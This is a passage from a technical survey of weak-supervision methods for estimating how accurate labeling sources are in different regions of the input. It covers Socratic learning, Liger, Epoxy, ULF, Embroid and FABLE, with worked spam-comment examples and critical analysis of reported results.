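and the odds that its vote is correct are $e^{2w_j(x)}$ to 1, which makes its local accuracy parameter $a_j(x) = \tanh w_j(x)$. In the two-region spam example, let the single feature be 1 for comments under software tutorials and −1 for comments under music videos. Giving each rule $\phi = 0.55$ and $W = -0.55$ yields a weight of 1.10 under music videos and 0 under tutorials, so $a$ is 0.8 and 0, as it should be. The crowd worker gets $\phi = 0.69$ and $W = 0$, for an $a$ of 0.6 in both regions.

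Three features divide the data into up to eight subsets, but each source has only four parameters because the adjustments are added together. As a result, a source's weight can't change arbitrarily where two features coincide.

Finding the right feature doesn't guarantee the right accuracies. Splitting the rules by hand gave the right accuracies under the tutorials only because the worker's 0.6 carried over from the music videos. The augmented model lets every source's accuracy change between regions, so the 0.6 need not carry over. The model could fit the votes under the tutorials equally well by assigning high accuracy to the link rule and chance accuracy to the worker.

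### What the recovery theorem covers

Varma and colleagues prove that LASSO finds the relevant features with high probability if there are enough unlabeled inputs. The number needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidate features. At a 5% risk of failure, going from 100 candidates to the 122,846 they used on one task multiplies the required number of inputs by about 1.8.

The theorem has four conditions:

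- no irrelevant feature may be too close to a combination of the relevant ones;
- the relevant features may not depend too much on each other;
- each relevant feature must help to predict the disagreement by at least a fixed amount;
- the irrelevant features must be almost unrelated to whatever disagreement the relevant ones leave unexplained.

The first condition is hard to meet with text. Two unrelated phrases that each occur in 1% of documents are both absent from 98% of them. With presence coded as 1 and absence as −1, the two features are nearly identical in the regression unless someone centres them first. The supporting simulation has 100 features, three of them relevant, which is a much easier problem than one with a vocabulary of over 100,000.

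More importantly, none of the theorem's conditions involve the true label, so "relevant" means relevant to the disagreement between two models. A feature may predict disagreement because the sources fail where it is present, which is what the method is meant to detect. But it may also mark inputs that the end model handles badly, such as sarcastic comments that crowd workers label correctly and a word-counting classifier gets wrong. Neither the theorem nor the regression distinguishes these cases. Refitting the label model offers some protection, because the votes may show no change in accuracy for a useless feature, but this protection depends on whether the votes can reveal such a change.

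### Results on four tasks

Varma and colleagues tested the method on two medical tasks, a crowdsourcing task and an image task:

- CDR, the chemical–disease task described earlier, had 33 sources, made up of hand-written rules and a knowledge base.
- Disease tagging, which looks for mentions of diseases in medical abstracts, had 16 such sources.
- The Twitter task, on the sentiment of tweets, had 503 crowd workers.
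- The image task, built from the MS-COCO collection of captioned pictures, asks whether a picture contains a person. Its three rules read the caption and its end model sees the picture.

The scores below are the end model's F1 on the medical tasks and its accuracy on the other two. Full supervision means training the same end model on gold labels.

| Task and end model | One accuracy per source | Socratic learning | Gain | After people also edited the sources | Full supervision |
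|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDR, logistic regression | 48.86 | 52.19 | 3.33 | 52.29 | 54.80 |
| CDR, LSTM | 53.80 | 54.70 | 0.90 | 55.30 | 58.40 |
| Disease tagging, logistic regression | 78.63 | 79.72 | 1.09 | 80.87 | 86.47 |
| Disease tagging, LSTM | 70.96 | 71.95 | 0.99 | 72.55 | 81.65 |
| Twitter, logistic regression | 65.04 | 67.48 | 2.44 | 68.29 | not available |
| MS-COCO, AlexNet | 59.47 | 61.70 | 2.23 | 63.94 | 65.08 |

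(An LSTM is a neural network that reads text word by word, and AlexNet is an image classifier.)

Socratic learning improved every score, with three added features on each medical task and two on each of the others. The gains are modest, though, and Varma and colleagues report only one score per setting, without showing how much scores varied over repeated runs. On both medical tasks, the choice of end model mattered more than Socratic learning did. On CDR, for example, the LSTM without Socratic learning beat logistic regression with it.

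One version of the abstract claims an error reduction of up to 56%. This is the share of the gap to full supervision that the method closed. On CDR, it closed 3.33 of the 5.94 points between 48.86 and 54.80. If error is measured in the usual way, as the distance to a perfect score, the reduction is 6.5%. Another version claims a gain of 4.47 points and an 80% reduction on the image task. Those figures include improvements that people made by hand, which account for half of the 4.47 points.

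The label model itself improved by only 0.26 to 0.71 points. Varma and colleagues explain that this comparison rounds each probability to a yes or no, so it misses improvements in the probabilities that don't change the label. That is plausible, but it doesn't fully account for the detailed CDR scores, where the label model and the end model improved in different ways. The label model's precision rose from 81.1% to 86.0%, but it found slightly fewer of the true relations. The end model, a logistic regression trained on the label model's output, fell in precision from 57.1% to 51.5%, but it found 53.0% of the true relations instead of 42.7%. The change in the labels clearly altered what the end model learned.

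### What people learned from the selected features

The selected features are the best evidence that the disagreement can point to a real failure. One disease-tagging rule rejected a candidate if the word "anesthesia" appeared nearby. LASSO selected a feature for "induction of", a phrase that often occurs with "anesthesia" in descriptions of surgery, and the refitted label model lowered its estimate of the rule's accuracy where the phrase was present. Biomedical experts confirmed that this was right, since surgical reports often name possible diseases. On CDR, a feature for the word "toxicity" raised the estimated accuracy of rules that look for words such as "induce" and "associated". If a text says that a chemical is toxic, a rule that treats "induce" as a sign of causation is more likely to be correct.

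Experts had already spent weeks tuning these rules, so finding anything new in them is a good sign. When they edited their sources using the selected features, the disease tagger with logistic regression gained another 1.15 points, slightly more than the automatic correction had added. On CDR, the same kind of model gained only 0.10 points. The image task gained 2.24 points, but nobody had tuned its three rules before, and reviewing them again might have improved them even without the selected features. No comparison group edited their rules without seeing the features.

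### When does disagreement carry information?

The end model is trained on the label model's output, so it can correct errors in that output only if something prevents it from reproducing it exactly. This could be a limit on what the end model can represent, a penalty on complexity or a different view of the input.

Suppose first that the end model in the spam example represents the comments' content well and tends to give comments with the same content the same label. Most of the label model's labels are right in both regions (95.4% under music videos and 65% under tutorials), so the most common label for each kind of content is the true one, and the end model learns it. Its labels then differ from the label model's on 4.6% of comments under music videos and 35% under tutorials, which are exactly the comments the label model got wrong.

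Now suppose that the end model sees only the region and the clue words that the two rules use. When the rules agree, both models follow them. When the rules split, the label model follows the worker, whose vote the end model can't reliably predict from its inputs. The two models disagree on 9% of comments under music videos and 25% under tutorials. The higher rate still singles out tutorials, but the label model is right in 80% of the disagreements there, and six in seven of its errors under tutorials cause no disagreement.

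Socratic learning could still select the right feature in the second case, because it uses disagreement between the label model and the end model to find a region, not to decide which model is right about a comment. This makes it more tolerant of the end model's mistakes than a method that replaces the label model's labels with the end model's. But it can't correct the rules if they fail together. In the variant where both rules vote "not spam" on every comment under a tutorial, the end model copies them perfectly there. LASSO might still select the feature because disagreement is unusually low in that region, but the refitted label model would then rate both rules as perfect there, since they never contradict each other.

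*Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) gives conditions under which a student model corrects its teacher. The main one, expansion, requires that wrongly labeled inputs have many correctly labeled neighbours, such as paraphrases. If the student treats most neighbours alike, it can't copy the wrong labels without also getting many of the correct ones wrong, which would raise its training error. But if a source fails throughout a region and the label model follows it, wrongly labeled inputs there have few correctly labeled neighbours. The end model is therefore most likely to copy the errors that are most important for Socratic learning to find.

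In their experiment, the teacher labels film reviews by whether "incredible" or "horrible" occurs more often. A student that counts words could reproduce this rule exactly and never disagree with it. Lang and colleagues instead trained a linear classifier on embeddings, the vectors a pretrained language model assigns to texts. On negative reviews, the rule was wrong 11% of the time and the student 4%. On positive reviews, the rule was wrong 33% of the time and the student 35%, although the student disagreed with the rule on 29% of them. The student disagreed more often where the rule was worse, as Socratic learning requires. But the figures imply that it was right in about four fifths of the disagreements on negative reviews and slightly under half of those on positive ones, which is no better than chance. (These fractions are approximate because each figure for the student is the worst of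 five runs.)

Other work on students of weaker teachers gives reasons for and against trusting the signal. *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2024) relates the student's improvement over its teacher to how much the two disagree. Moniri and Hassani (2025), in *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, show in a simplified model that a student can learn easy features from the teacher and use its own pretraining for harder ones that the teacher can't capture. But *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) found that, in many cases, students trained on a weaker model's labels agree with it noticeably more often than it is right, so they must be copying some of its errors. Bigger students disagreed with it more, so a stronger end model might not simply become better at copying.

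### Keeping the end model from seeing the labels it checks

Socratic learning compares the two models on the same inputs that trained the end model, which makes copying easier. *ULF* (Sedova and Roth, 2022) avoids part of this problem with cross-validation. It groups inputs by which labeling functions match them, trains a classifier on some of the groups and applies it to the rest. If a function matches many held-out inputs that the classifier confidently assigns to another class, ULF moves part of the function's vote to that class. In the YouTube spam data, the word "my" counts as a sign of spam, but it also appears in non-spam comments, such as one about a daughter who loves the songs, so ULF weakens the word's link to spam. A function can match inputs in several groups, however, so it can still influence the classifier used to check it.

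On six text datasets, Sedova and Roth report an average score of 68.4, compared with 66.8 for the best alternative. Much of this result depends on an extra self-training step, in which a classifier continues to learn from its own predictions. Without that step, their method averages 63.5 and Snorkel's label model averages 64.8. They warn that their method may work less well if most sources are highly unreliable, because the held-out classifier would then learn from mostly bad labels.

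Their correction changes a function in the same way across the whole dataset. A function based on the word "my" gets one new balance between spam and genuine comments, even if the word is a good sign of spam under music videos and a poor one under tutorials.

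## How do embeddings give an accuracy for each region?

Socratic learning searches a large set of features for the few that mark regions where a source fails. Pretrained embeddings can make that search unnecessary. If a language model assigns nearby vectors to texts with similar meanings, a neighbourhood of vectors already forms a region, and one can fit a label model inside it. *Shoring Up the Foundations*, by Chen and colleagues, uses this idea in a method called Liger. Liger groups the inputs into clusters and estimates each source's accuracy separately in each cluster. When a source abstains on an input, Liger can also use that source's vote on a similar input. Borrowing votes in this way accounts for most of the improvement in the published results.

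### One label model per cluster

Liger needs unlabeled inputs, the sources' votes on them and an embedding model, which it doesn't retrain. Leaving borrowed votes aside for now, it works as follows:

1. Compute the embedding of every input and group the embeddings with K-means, an algorithm that places $s$ centres so that inputs lie close to their nearest centre.
2. Within each cluster, measure how often each pair of sources agrees on the inputs where both vote.
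3. Apply the triplet method to these agreements. This gives an accuracy parameter $a_i(C)$ for each source $i$ in each cluster $C$, averaged over all possible pairs of partner sources.
4. For a new input, find its cluster and combine the votes with Bayes' rule:

$$\Pr(y \mid \lambda, C) \;\propto\; \Pr(y \mid C)\prod_{i\,:\,\lambda_i \neq 0} \frac{1 + \lambda_i\, y\, a_i(C)}{2}.$$

The product runs over the sources that vote, and $\Pr(y \mid C)$ is the class balance, the share of the cluster's inputs that have label $y$. Chen and colleagues also estimate each source's coverage in each cluster, but coverage is the same for both labels in their model, so it cancels.

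Suppose that in the spam example the phrase rule and the link rule are right 60% of the time under software tutorials ($a = 0.2$) instead of 50%, and everything else stays the same. If K-means separates the tutorials from the music videos perfectly, the agreements under tutorials are 0.04 between the two rules and 0.12 between either rule and the crowd worker. From these, the triplet method recovers the correct values of 0.2 for each rule and 0.6 for the worker. When both rules vote "spam" and the worker votes "not spam", the odds on spam are $1.5 \times 1.5 / 4 \approx 0.56$ to 1, a probability of 36%, so Liger outputs "not spam". Under music videos, the same votes give a probability of 95%. A label model with one accuracy per source would give 82% for both kinds of video.

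K-means doesn't use the votes, though, so its clusters need not match the regions where the sources fail. For example, comments under tutorials may look much like comments under music videos. Suppose one cluster is 80% music-video comments and the other is 80% tutorial comments. In the tutorial cluster, the triplet method gives 0.40 for the rules, whose true average there is 0.32, and 0.48 for the worker, whose true value is 0.6. When the rules outvote the worker, Liger gives their label a probability of 66%, but it is right only 46% of the time. The accuracies of the two rules still rise and fall together within the cluster, so some of the covariance that distorted the pooled model's estimates remains.

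The triplet formula gives the size of each accuracy value but not its sign. To settle the sign, Chen and colleagues assume that every source beats guessing in every cluster, which is a much stronger condition than beating guessing on average over the dataset. If a rule is wrong 70% of the time in some cluster, its true value there is −0.4, but Liger would estimate +0.4 and treat the rule as right 70% of the time. The method can therefore detect that a source is weak in a region, but not that it is misleading there.

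The algorithm also assumes that the class balance of each cluster is known. In their experiments, Chen and colleagues estimate it from a development set with gold labels, so these labels directly affect the pseudolabels. If every source abstains on a comment, Bayes' rule gives a pseudolabel based only on the class balance, which is the share of spam among the gold-labeled comments in that cluster. One of their tasks has 50 gold labels and three clusters, which leaves about 17 gold labels for each estimate.

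### Borrowing votes from similar inputs

The borrowing step comes from an earlier method called Epoxy, which many of the same researchers described in *Train and You'll Miss It*. Labeling functions are often accurate but vote on few inputs, so Epoxy extends their votes to nearby inputs. When a source abstains on an input, Epoxy finds the nearest input on which that source did vote, and copies the vote only if this neighbour lies within a set radius. For example, the phrase rule abstains on "have a look at my new channel", but it could borrow its "spam" vote on "check out my new channel". Epoxy does not estimate local accuracies.

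Epoxy was designed to be fast. It extends the rules to new wordings in under half a second, while training a deep end model can take hours. *Train and You'll Miss It* reports an average gain of 4.1 points over a plain label model on six text and video tasks, counting each of the three video tasks twice, once for each of two image networks. The gains ranged from 0.9 points for finding rallies in tennis broadcasts to 14.6 points for recognising basketball videos. Epoxy also came within 0.7 points, on average, of deep networks trained on an ordinary label model's output.

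On every task, performance rose as the radius grew, then fell once the sources were extended too far. Using one radius for all sources, instead of tuning one for each, lowered performance by 3.0 points on average.

Chen and colleagues took over this step in Liger and proved a bound on how much accuracy a source loses when it votes on borrowed ground. If $a$ is its accuracy parameter on its original inputs, its accuracy parameter on the new ones is at least

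$$a - (1 + \beta)\,M(r).$$

Here $M(r)$ is an upper bound on the probability that an input the source votes on has a neighbour within radius $r$ that the source doesn't vote on and whose true label is different. $\beta$ is the source's accuracy parameter near the border of the new area. If $a$ and $\beta$ are both 0.8 and $M(r)$ is 0.1, the borrowed votes have an accuracy parameter of at least 0.62, so at least 81% of them are right. If $M(r)$ is 0.3, the guarantee falls to 63%.

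A second result is that the borrowed votes reduce the remaining uncertainty about the label by at least $2p(1-q)^2\bar a^2$, where $p$ is the share of inputs that gain a vote, $\bar a$ is the accuracy parameter of the borrowed votes and $q$ is the average probability that the other sources give to the correct label on those inputs. Borrowing is therefore most useful where the other sources give the correct label a low probability. For the label model to use the borrowed votes well, both their accuracy and their sign still have to be right.

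The second result, like the rest of the theory, assumes that the sources remain conditionally independent after they borrow votes, but borrowing can correlate their errors. If the phrase rule and the link rule borrow from the same neighbouring comment, which both label correctly, and the new comment has the opposite true label, both borrowed votes are wrong for the same reason. Such shared errors make the rules agree more often than independent sources would, so the triplet method overestimates their accuracy. The larger the radius, the more often this will happen.

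### What smoothness and the number of clusters do

Chen and colleagues also bound the error of the clustered label model without borrowed votes. They measure error as expected cross-entropy and divide it into bias, variance and an irreducible part. The irreducible part is the uncertainty about the label that would remain even if one knew every accuracy exactly. For the rest, they show that

$$\text{bias} \;\le\; 2d\,(K_y + mK_\lambda + mK_{\lambda,0}),$$

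$$\text{variance} \;\le\; \frac{ms}{n}\left[\frac{3\alpha(1-b^2)}{8b^2(1-a_{\max}^2)}\left(\frac{1}{b^4}+\frac{2}{b^2}\right)+1\right],$$

up to terms that shrink faster than $1/n$. There are $m$ sources, $s$ clusters of equal size and $n$ unlabeled inputs.

The bias comes from treating all inputs in a cluster alike. It depends on $d$, the average cluster diameter, where a cluster's diameter is the largest distance between two of its inputs, and on three smoothness constants. The constants limit how fast three things can change with distance in the embedding space. $K_y$ applies to the probability of each label, $K_\lambda$ to how a source votes given the true label, and $K_{\lambda,0}$ to the source's coverage. An embedding is smooth for a task if these constants are small. If a source's accuracy hardly changes across a cluster, one number describes it well there, even if the cluster is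 large.

The variance comes from estimating accuracies from a limited number of inputs. It grows in proportion to the number of clusters, $s$, because each cluster has only $n/s$ inputs. It also grows with $\alpha$, which is large when sources often abstain. It rises very steeply as $b$, the lowest agreement between any two sources in any cluster, approaches zero. Here $a_{\max}$ is the highest accuracy parameter of any source in any cluster. Adding clusters tends to reduce the bias but always raises the variance bound. The plain label model of Fu and colleagues is the case with a single cluster, which has the lowest variance and the most bias.

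If three sources vote on every input, with agreements of at least 0.48 and accuracy parameters of at most 0.8, as under music videos in the spam example, the variance is at most about $290s/n$. With 10,000 inputs, this bound is 0.03 for one cluster and 0.29 for ten. For comparison, a coin flip between two labels has a cross-entropy of 0.69. But the real spam task has 1,586 training comments, and its average source votes on only 16% of them. With the other values unchanged, the bound is above 1 even for a single cluster, so it shows the direction of each effect but doesn't help choose the number of clusters.

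Chen and colleagues confirmed the trade-off on synthetic data. They generated 1,000 inputs from each of two label models with different accuracies and fitted one, two, four or eight clusters. Two clusters gave the lowest error. One cluster mixed the two models, while four or eight estimated the same accuracies from less data per cluster. They divided the clusters along the true boundary between the two models, so the test doesn't show whether K-means would have found those clusters.

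A handful of clusters also may not reduce the bias much. In a space with $D$ independent directions, halving the diameter of every cluster can take on the order of $2^D$ clusters. With ten directions, that is about a thousand clusters, each of which needs enough inputs for the triplet method. Five or six clusters can separate broad topics, which may be all that a task needs, but they can't capture accuracy that varies in many directions at once.

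Chen and colleagues measured smoothness on real data by counting how often neighbouring inputs have different gold labels. On the basketball task, they compared embeddings from CLIP, a model trained on images and text, with those from two image classifiers and with raw pixels. CLIP's embeddings were the smoothest, and Liger performed best with them.

On Spouse, the marriage task, Liger's results depend on how the embedding is computed. One sentence can mention several pairs of people. If the embedding model receives only the sentence, every pair gets the same vector, even if one pair is married and another is not, so no radius can separate them. Chen and colleagues therefore appended a question asking whether the two people are spouses. This raised Liger's F1 from 48.5 to 52.2 and made the embeddings smoother. Putting the question before the sentence instead gave an F1 of 50.2.

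These measurements concern the labels and, in the appendix, coverage. The constant $K_\lambda$ is more relevant to local accuracies, but Chen and colleagues set it to zero instead of measuring it, on the grounds that their sources are "unimodal", which apparently means that each source votes for only one class. When a spam-only rule votes, it always votes "spam", whatever the region, so $K_\lambda$ is zero by definition. But the rule can still be right about comments under music videos and wrong about comments under tutorials.

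Such rules also violate the theorem's assumption that a source is equally accurate on both classes. Their agreement doesn't depend on their accuracy, so if all sources are of this kind, the triplet formula gives each of them perfect accuracy in every cluster. Any working implementation has to treat them differently, and the theorem doesn't cover that case.

### Results on six tasks

Chen and colleagues tested Liger on the same six tasks used to test Epoxy, but with newer embeddings from GPT-3 for text and CLIP for video. The text tasks are spam comments, the sentiment of tweets about the weather, and Spouse. The video tasks are basketball videos, commercials in TV news, and tennis rallies. They used Liger's pseudolabels as predictions, without an end model.

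The development sets contain between 50 and 9,479 gold labels. Chen and colleagues used these labels to determine the class balances, the radii, and the number of clusters, for which they tried every value from one to ten. Liger therefore depends more on gold labels than its label model suggests. For comparison, the last column of the table shows results for a linear classifier trained on the same embeddings using only the development labels.

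| Task | Plain label model | Clusters only | Borrowed votes only | Full Liger (number of clusters) | Linear classifier on the gold labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | 83.6 | 92.0 | 94.0 | 95.0 (2) | 94.4 |
| Weather | 78.0 | 94.0 | 96.0 | 98.0 (3) | 90.0 |
| Spouse | 47.0 | 49.3 | 50.0 | 52.2 (6) | 15.7 |
| Basketball | 27.9 | 21.9 | 69.6 | 69.6 (2) | 79.3 |
| Commercial | 88.4 | 91.4 | 92.3 | 93.5 (3) | 93.0 |
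| Tennis | 82.0 | 81.3 | 83.3 | 83.3 (1) | 83.1 |
| Average | 67.8 | 71.7 | 80.9 | 81.9 | 75.9 |

(Scores are accuracy for Spam and Weather and F1 for the others.)

Liger beats the plain label model on every task, by 14.1 points on average. Its advantage over the linear classifier is less consistent. On Spam, Commercial and Tennis, the two are less than a point apart, and on Basketball the classifier is almost 10 points better. Liger is clearly ahead on Weather and far ahead on Spouse, where a linear classifier can't extract the relationship from the embedding but the hand-written rules can detect it.

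Chen and colleagues also trained the linear classifier on Liger's pseudolabels together with the gold labels. This raised its average score by 7.2 points, but Spouse alone accounted for almost four fifths of that gain. Three of the other five tasks improved by less than a point, and Spam improved by exactly one. When Liger's labels were too inaccurate, as on Basketball, Chen and colleagues trained on fewer of them to avoid making the classifier worse.

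### How much of the gain comes from local accuracies?

In the results of Chen and colleagues, extending the votes alone adds an average of 13.1 points to the plain label model, and partitioning the embedding space alone adds 3.8. They swap these two figures in their text. Once the votes are extended, partitioning improves the average by only 1.1 points.

Basketball distorts these averages. Borrowed votes more than doubled its F1, while clusters alone reduced it from 27.9 to 21.9. Without Basketball, borrowed votes alone add 7.3 points, clusters alone add 5.8, and the two together add 8.6. Clusters therefore help on their own, but they add only 1.3 points on top of borrowed votes, so most of their gain overlaps with that of borrowed votes. Some of the 1.3 points is also very uncertain, because the Weather test set has only 50 tweets and the 2-point difference there between borrowed votes and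 full Liger is a single tweet.

Class balances may explain why clustering and borrowing overlap so much, even though clusters refine accuracies and borrowing increases coverage. With clusters alone, an input without votes gets a pseudolabel from the gold labels in its cluster, so clustering also fills gaps in coverage. The best number of clusters mostly fits this explanation. Without borrowed votes, it was seven for Spam and five for both Weather and Commercial. With borrowed votes, it fell to two, three and three, though it rose from five to six for Spouse. If the clusters served mainly to estimate accuracies, one would expect the number to rise, since borrowed votes provide more data and should make smaller clusters practical. The development sets are small enough that chance may explain part of this pattern. The published ablation varies both the class balance and the accuracies between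 clusters, so separating their effects would require an experiment that varies only one of them.

So most of the headline gain comes from giving sources more inputs to vote on, but its size doesn't depend only on how many inputs are added. On Basketball, borrowing raised coverage by 8.3 percentage points and F1 rose by 41.7 points. On Tennis, coverage rose by 32.5 percentage points but F1 rose by only 1.3 points.

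On some tasks, the borrowing is hardly local either. In *Train and You'll Miss It*, the average source for the Weather task votes on 8.8% of the tweets. Liger raises coverage on that task by 90.2 points. If this figure also refers to the average source, nearly every source then votes on nearly every tweet and effectively becomes a nearest-neighbour classifier trained on its own votes. The same is true of Tennis, where the average source goes from 66.9% to about 99%.

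The choice of embedding seems to matter more than the clusters do. Epoxy and Liger without clusters are much the same method with different embeddings. Epoxy used BERT for text and, in its better video results, an image network called BiT-M. It averaged 72.9 over the six tasks, while Liger without clusters averaged 80.9 with GPT-3 and CLIP. On Basketball, Epoxy scored 42.5 and Liger without clusters scored 69.6. The radii may have been tuned differently in the two papers, so the embeddings may not account for the whole 8.0-point gap in the averages, but that gap is several times what the clusters add.

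The local accuracies are coarse. In the full method, the best number of clusters was between one and six. (The appendix lists eight for Spouse instead of six and two for Tennis instead of one.) With one cluster, as on Tennis, Liger has no local accuracies. The Commercial task has 64,130 training inputs in three clusters, so each accuracy describes around 21,000 of them. Three clusters may be enough to distinguish one kind of broadcast from another, but they are too coarse to give a source's accuracy on a particular frame.

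### Neighbours as extra sources

A language model that answers a prompt for every input never abstains, so borrowed votes can't increase its coverage. *Embroid* (Guha, Chen and colleagues, 2023) uses neighbours to correct the model's answers instead, on the premise that similar texts should usually get the same answer. If a model labels one contract clause as containing an audit provision but labels nine nearly identical clauses as not containing one, the first label is probably wrong.

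For each input and each of several embedding models, Embroid finds the $k$ nearest neighbours and averages the language model's answers on them, counting "yes" as 1 and "no" as −1. The neighbourhood then counts as an extra source, which votes "yes" if the average is above a threshold and "no" if it is below. An ordinary label model combines the language model's own answer with the neighbourhood votes, using the triplet method to estimate one accuracy for each source.

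Embroid's final probability depends on whether an input's neighbourhoods support the language model's answer, so it is lower where that answer differs from the model's answers on similar inputs. The accuracies in Embroid do not vary with the input.

Guha and colleagues set the threshold at the language model's average answer over the whole dataset, counting "yes" as 1 and "no" as −1. If a model answers "yes" 70% of the time, the threshold is 0.4. A neighbourhood with six "yes" and four "no" answers has an average of 0.2, so its vote is "no" even though most of its answers are "yes". This corrects a model that leans towards one answer everywhere, which is a different problem from being wrong in one region.

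Guha and colleagues tested Embroid on up to 95 text classification tasks from law, science and general subjects. Each prompt contained three labeled examples per class, and they used no other gold labels. With GPT-3.5, Embroid improved F1 in 80.6% of trials, and the average gain over all trials was 4.9 points. With the open model OPT, the figures were 91.2% and 11.6 points. Even on tasks where GPT-JT, another open model, already had an F1 above 80, Embroid improved F1 in 89% of cases, by an average of 4.1 points.

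On ten tasks with GPT-3.5, Embroid also did slightly better than adding worked explanations to the examples in the prompt. The explanations raised the average score from 76.3 to 80.1, Embroid raised it to 81.9, and using both raised it to 85.4.

The threshold may explain much of the larger gains for weaker models. The two classes are equally common in every task, so random guessing would score about 50 on macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the two classes. A majority vote over three OPT prompts scored 46.1. A model that scores below 50 probably gives one answer far too often, and centring the neighbourhood votes would help with that even if the model's errors were unrelated to region.

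Guha and colleagues also ran Liger on the language models' answers, treating each task's three prompts as separate sources. These sources never abstain, so Liger had no missing votes to fill in, and any benefit had to come from the clusters.

| Language model | FlyingSquid (one accuracy per source) | Liger | Embroid, one prompt | Embroid, three prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| J1-Jumbo | 50.5 | 48.7 | 60.4 | 64.5 |
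| GPT-3.5 | 82.1 | 82.5 | 83.9 | 86.0 |
| Bloom | 54.3 | 55.8 | 64.7 | 69.1 |
| OPT | 46.3 | 46.8 | 59.8 | 64.2 |
| GPT-JT | 70.1 | 69.4 | 75.1 | 79.0 |

(Macro-F1, averaged over 12 tasks for the first two models and 95 for the others.)

Liger did slightly better than FlyingSquid with three language models and slightly worse with two, and on average there was no difference. This fits the ablation on Liger's original tasks, where clusters added little once coverage was no longer a problem. However, this is a hard test for local accuracies because the triplet method needs sources that fail independently. The three sources here are the same language model with different examples in its prompt, so they probably fail on many of the same inputs.

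Embroid has a similar weakness. Its sources are one model's answer on an input and the same model's answers on the input's neighbours. This works well for scattered errors, because the neighbours can correct the model when it is wrong about a single comment and right about similar ones. But when the model is wrong throughout a region, as in the two-region spam example, the neighbourhood votes there are wrong too. Every embedding model finds neighbours in much the same region, so these votes agree, and the label model treats their agreement as evidence that they are accurate.

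The method's theory gives no guarantee in regions where the language model does badly. Guha and colleagues show that an input's neighbours reduce the uncertainty about its label by an amount that depends on how often the model is right on those neighbours. If the model is right on 70% of ten neighbours and the correct label has an initial probability of 25%, the reduction is at least 0.076 nats (complete uncertainty between two labels is 0.69 nats). But for one prompt and ten neighbours, the bound is positive only if the model is right on more than about 69% of them.

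Smoothness helped moderately here too. Across tasks, the correlation between the smoothness of the embeddings and Embroid's gain was 0.39, which corresponds to about 15% of the variation in gains. Using embeddings from the task's field improved results more reliably. With GPT-JT, two embedding models trained on scientific text beat two general ones on 92% of the science tasks, and two trained on legal text beat the general ones on 77% of the law tasks. Guha and colleagues chose tasks for which they expected sentence embeddings to contain the relevant information, so gains are likely to be smaller on tasks like Spouse, where similar texts can have different labels.

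### Using the examples that inspired a rule

All of these methods treat the labeling functions as finished programs and use only their votes. But people usually write a labeling function after reading particular examples, and those examples are evidence about where the function applies. Someone who writes a rule that flags "check out" after reading comments under music videos has reason to trust it there, but can only guess whether it also works under tutorials.

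*Nemo* (Hsieh, Zhang and Ratner, 2022) describes writing labeling functions as an interactive procedure in which a system selects development examples, shows them to a user and receives new functions in return. Nemo tries to select examples that will lead to informative functions. When it trains the label model, it uses information from the development process to "contextualize" the resulting functions.

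A system that stored the embedding of the example that prompted each rule could give the rule less weight on inputs farther from that example. Unlike K-means, this would give each rule its own region, and it would not need agreement with other sources to locate that region. However, distance is only a proxy for accuracy. A rule may work just as well on distant inputs, or fail on inputs very close to its example, and a weight based on distance alone would be wrong in both cases.

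Hsieh and colleagues report that Nemo makes the whole labeling process 20% more productive on average, and as much as 47% more productive on one task, than the prevailing approach. These figures combine the effects of selecting examples and using context, so they don't measure how much knowing a rule's origin contributes by itself.

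## Can a model learn how far to trust each source on each input?

Liger forms its clusters without using the votes, and a weight based on the distance from a rule's original example uses no evidence about where the rule is right. A more direct approach is to fit a function that outputs how far to trust each source on a given input. Without gold labels, though, the data don't show which inputs a source labeled correctly, so the function needs another form of supervision. The methods differ mainly in what supervision they use.

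### Patterns of reliability

*Leveraging Instance Features for Label Aggregation in Programmatic Weak Supervision* (Zhang, Song and Ratner, 2022) introduced FABLE, a label model which assumes that the sources follow one of a few patterns on each input. Each pattern contains a complete table of Dawid–Skene error rates for every source. In the spam example, one pattern might describe comments on which the phrase rule and the link rule both work well, and another might describe comments on which both are no better than chance. EBCC, an earlier crowdsourcing model, uses the same kind of patterns but mixes them in the same proportions for every input, whereas FABLE predicts the proportions from the input.

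Write $v_{jkm}(l)$ for the probability that source $j$ votes for label $l$ when the true label is $k$ and pattern $m$ applies. The probability of a set of votes is then

$$\Pr(\lambda \mid Y = k, x) = \sum_{m=1}^{M} w_{km}(x) \prod_{j\,:\,\lambda_j \neq 0} v_{jkm}(\lambda_j).$$

Each class has its own $M$ patterns. Zhang and colleagues use three, because more patterns mean more parameters and a greater risk of overfitting.

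The weights $w_{km}(x)$ come from a Gaussian process, a way to fit an unknown function on the assumption that similar inputs have similar values. For text, FABLE measures similarity by the angle between embeddings from the language model RoBERTa. The process gives each class and pattern a score $f_{km}(x)$, and

$$w_{km}(x) = \frac{\sigma(f_{km}(x))}{\sum_{n=1}^{M}\sigma(f_{kn}(x))},$$

where the sigmoid function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1.

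Under pattern $m$, source $j$ is right about an input of class $k$ with probability $v_{jkm}(k)$. Its local accuracy is therefore a weighted average of its accuracies under the patterns:

$$p_{jk}(x) = \sum_{m=1}^{M} w_{km}(x)\, v_{jkm}(k).$$

Suppose there are two patterns, the same for both classes. The two rules are each right 90% of the time in the first pattern and 50% in the second, while the crowd worker is right 80% of the time in both. A comment under a tutorial on music software resembles both kinds of comment, so we give the first pattern a weight of 0.7 and the second 0.3. Each rule then has a local accuracy of $0.7 \times 0.9 + 0.3 \times 0.5 = 0.78$, and the worker has 0.8.

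If both rules vote "spam" and the worker votes "not spam", treating these three accuracies as independent gives a 76% probability of spam. FABLE applies Bayes' rule to the whole mixture instead, and the odds on spam are

$$\frac{0.7 \times 0.9 \times 0.9 \times 0.2 + 0.3 \times 0.5 \times 0.5 \times 0.2}{0.7 \times 0.1 \times 0.1 \times 0.8 + 0.3 \times 0.5 \times 0.5 \times 0.8} \approx 1.96,$$

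a probability of 66%. The lower figure is the correct one under these assumptions, because when one rule is guessing the other is too. The patterns therefore capture the shared weak spots that mislead the triplet method, at least if the model finds the right patterns.

Three patterns can't describe every arrangement, however. If three rules each fail in a different region and all work in a fourth, describing them takes four patterns per class. With three, FABLE has to represent at least one region as a blend of the others. A task with dozens of sources could easily have more than three combinations of strong and weak ones.

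### What the printed settings imply

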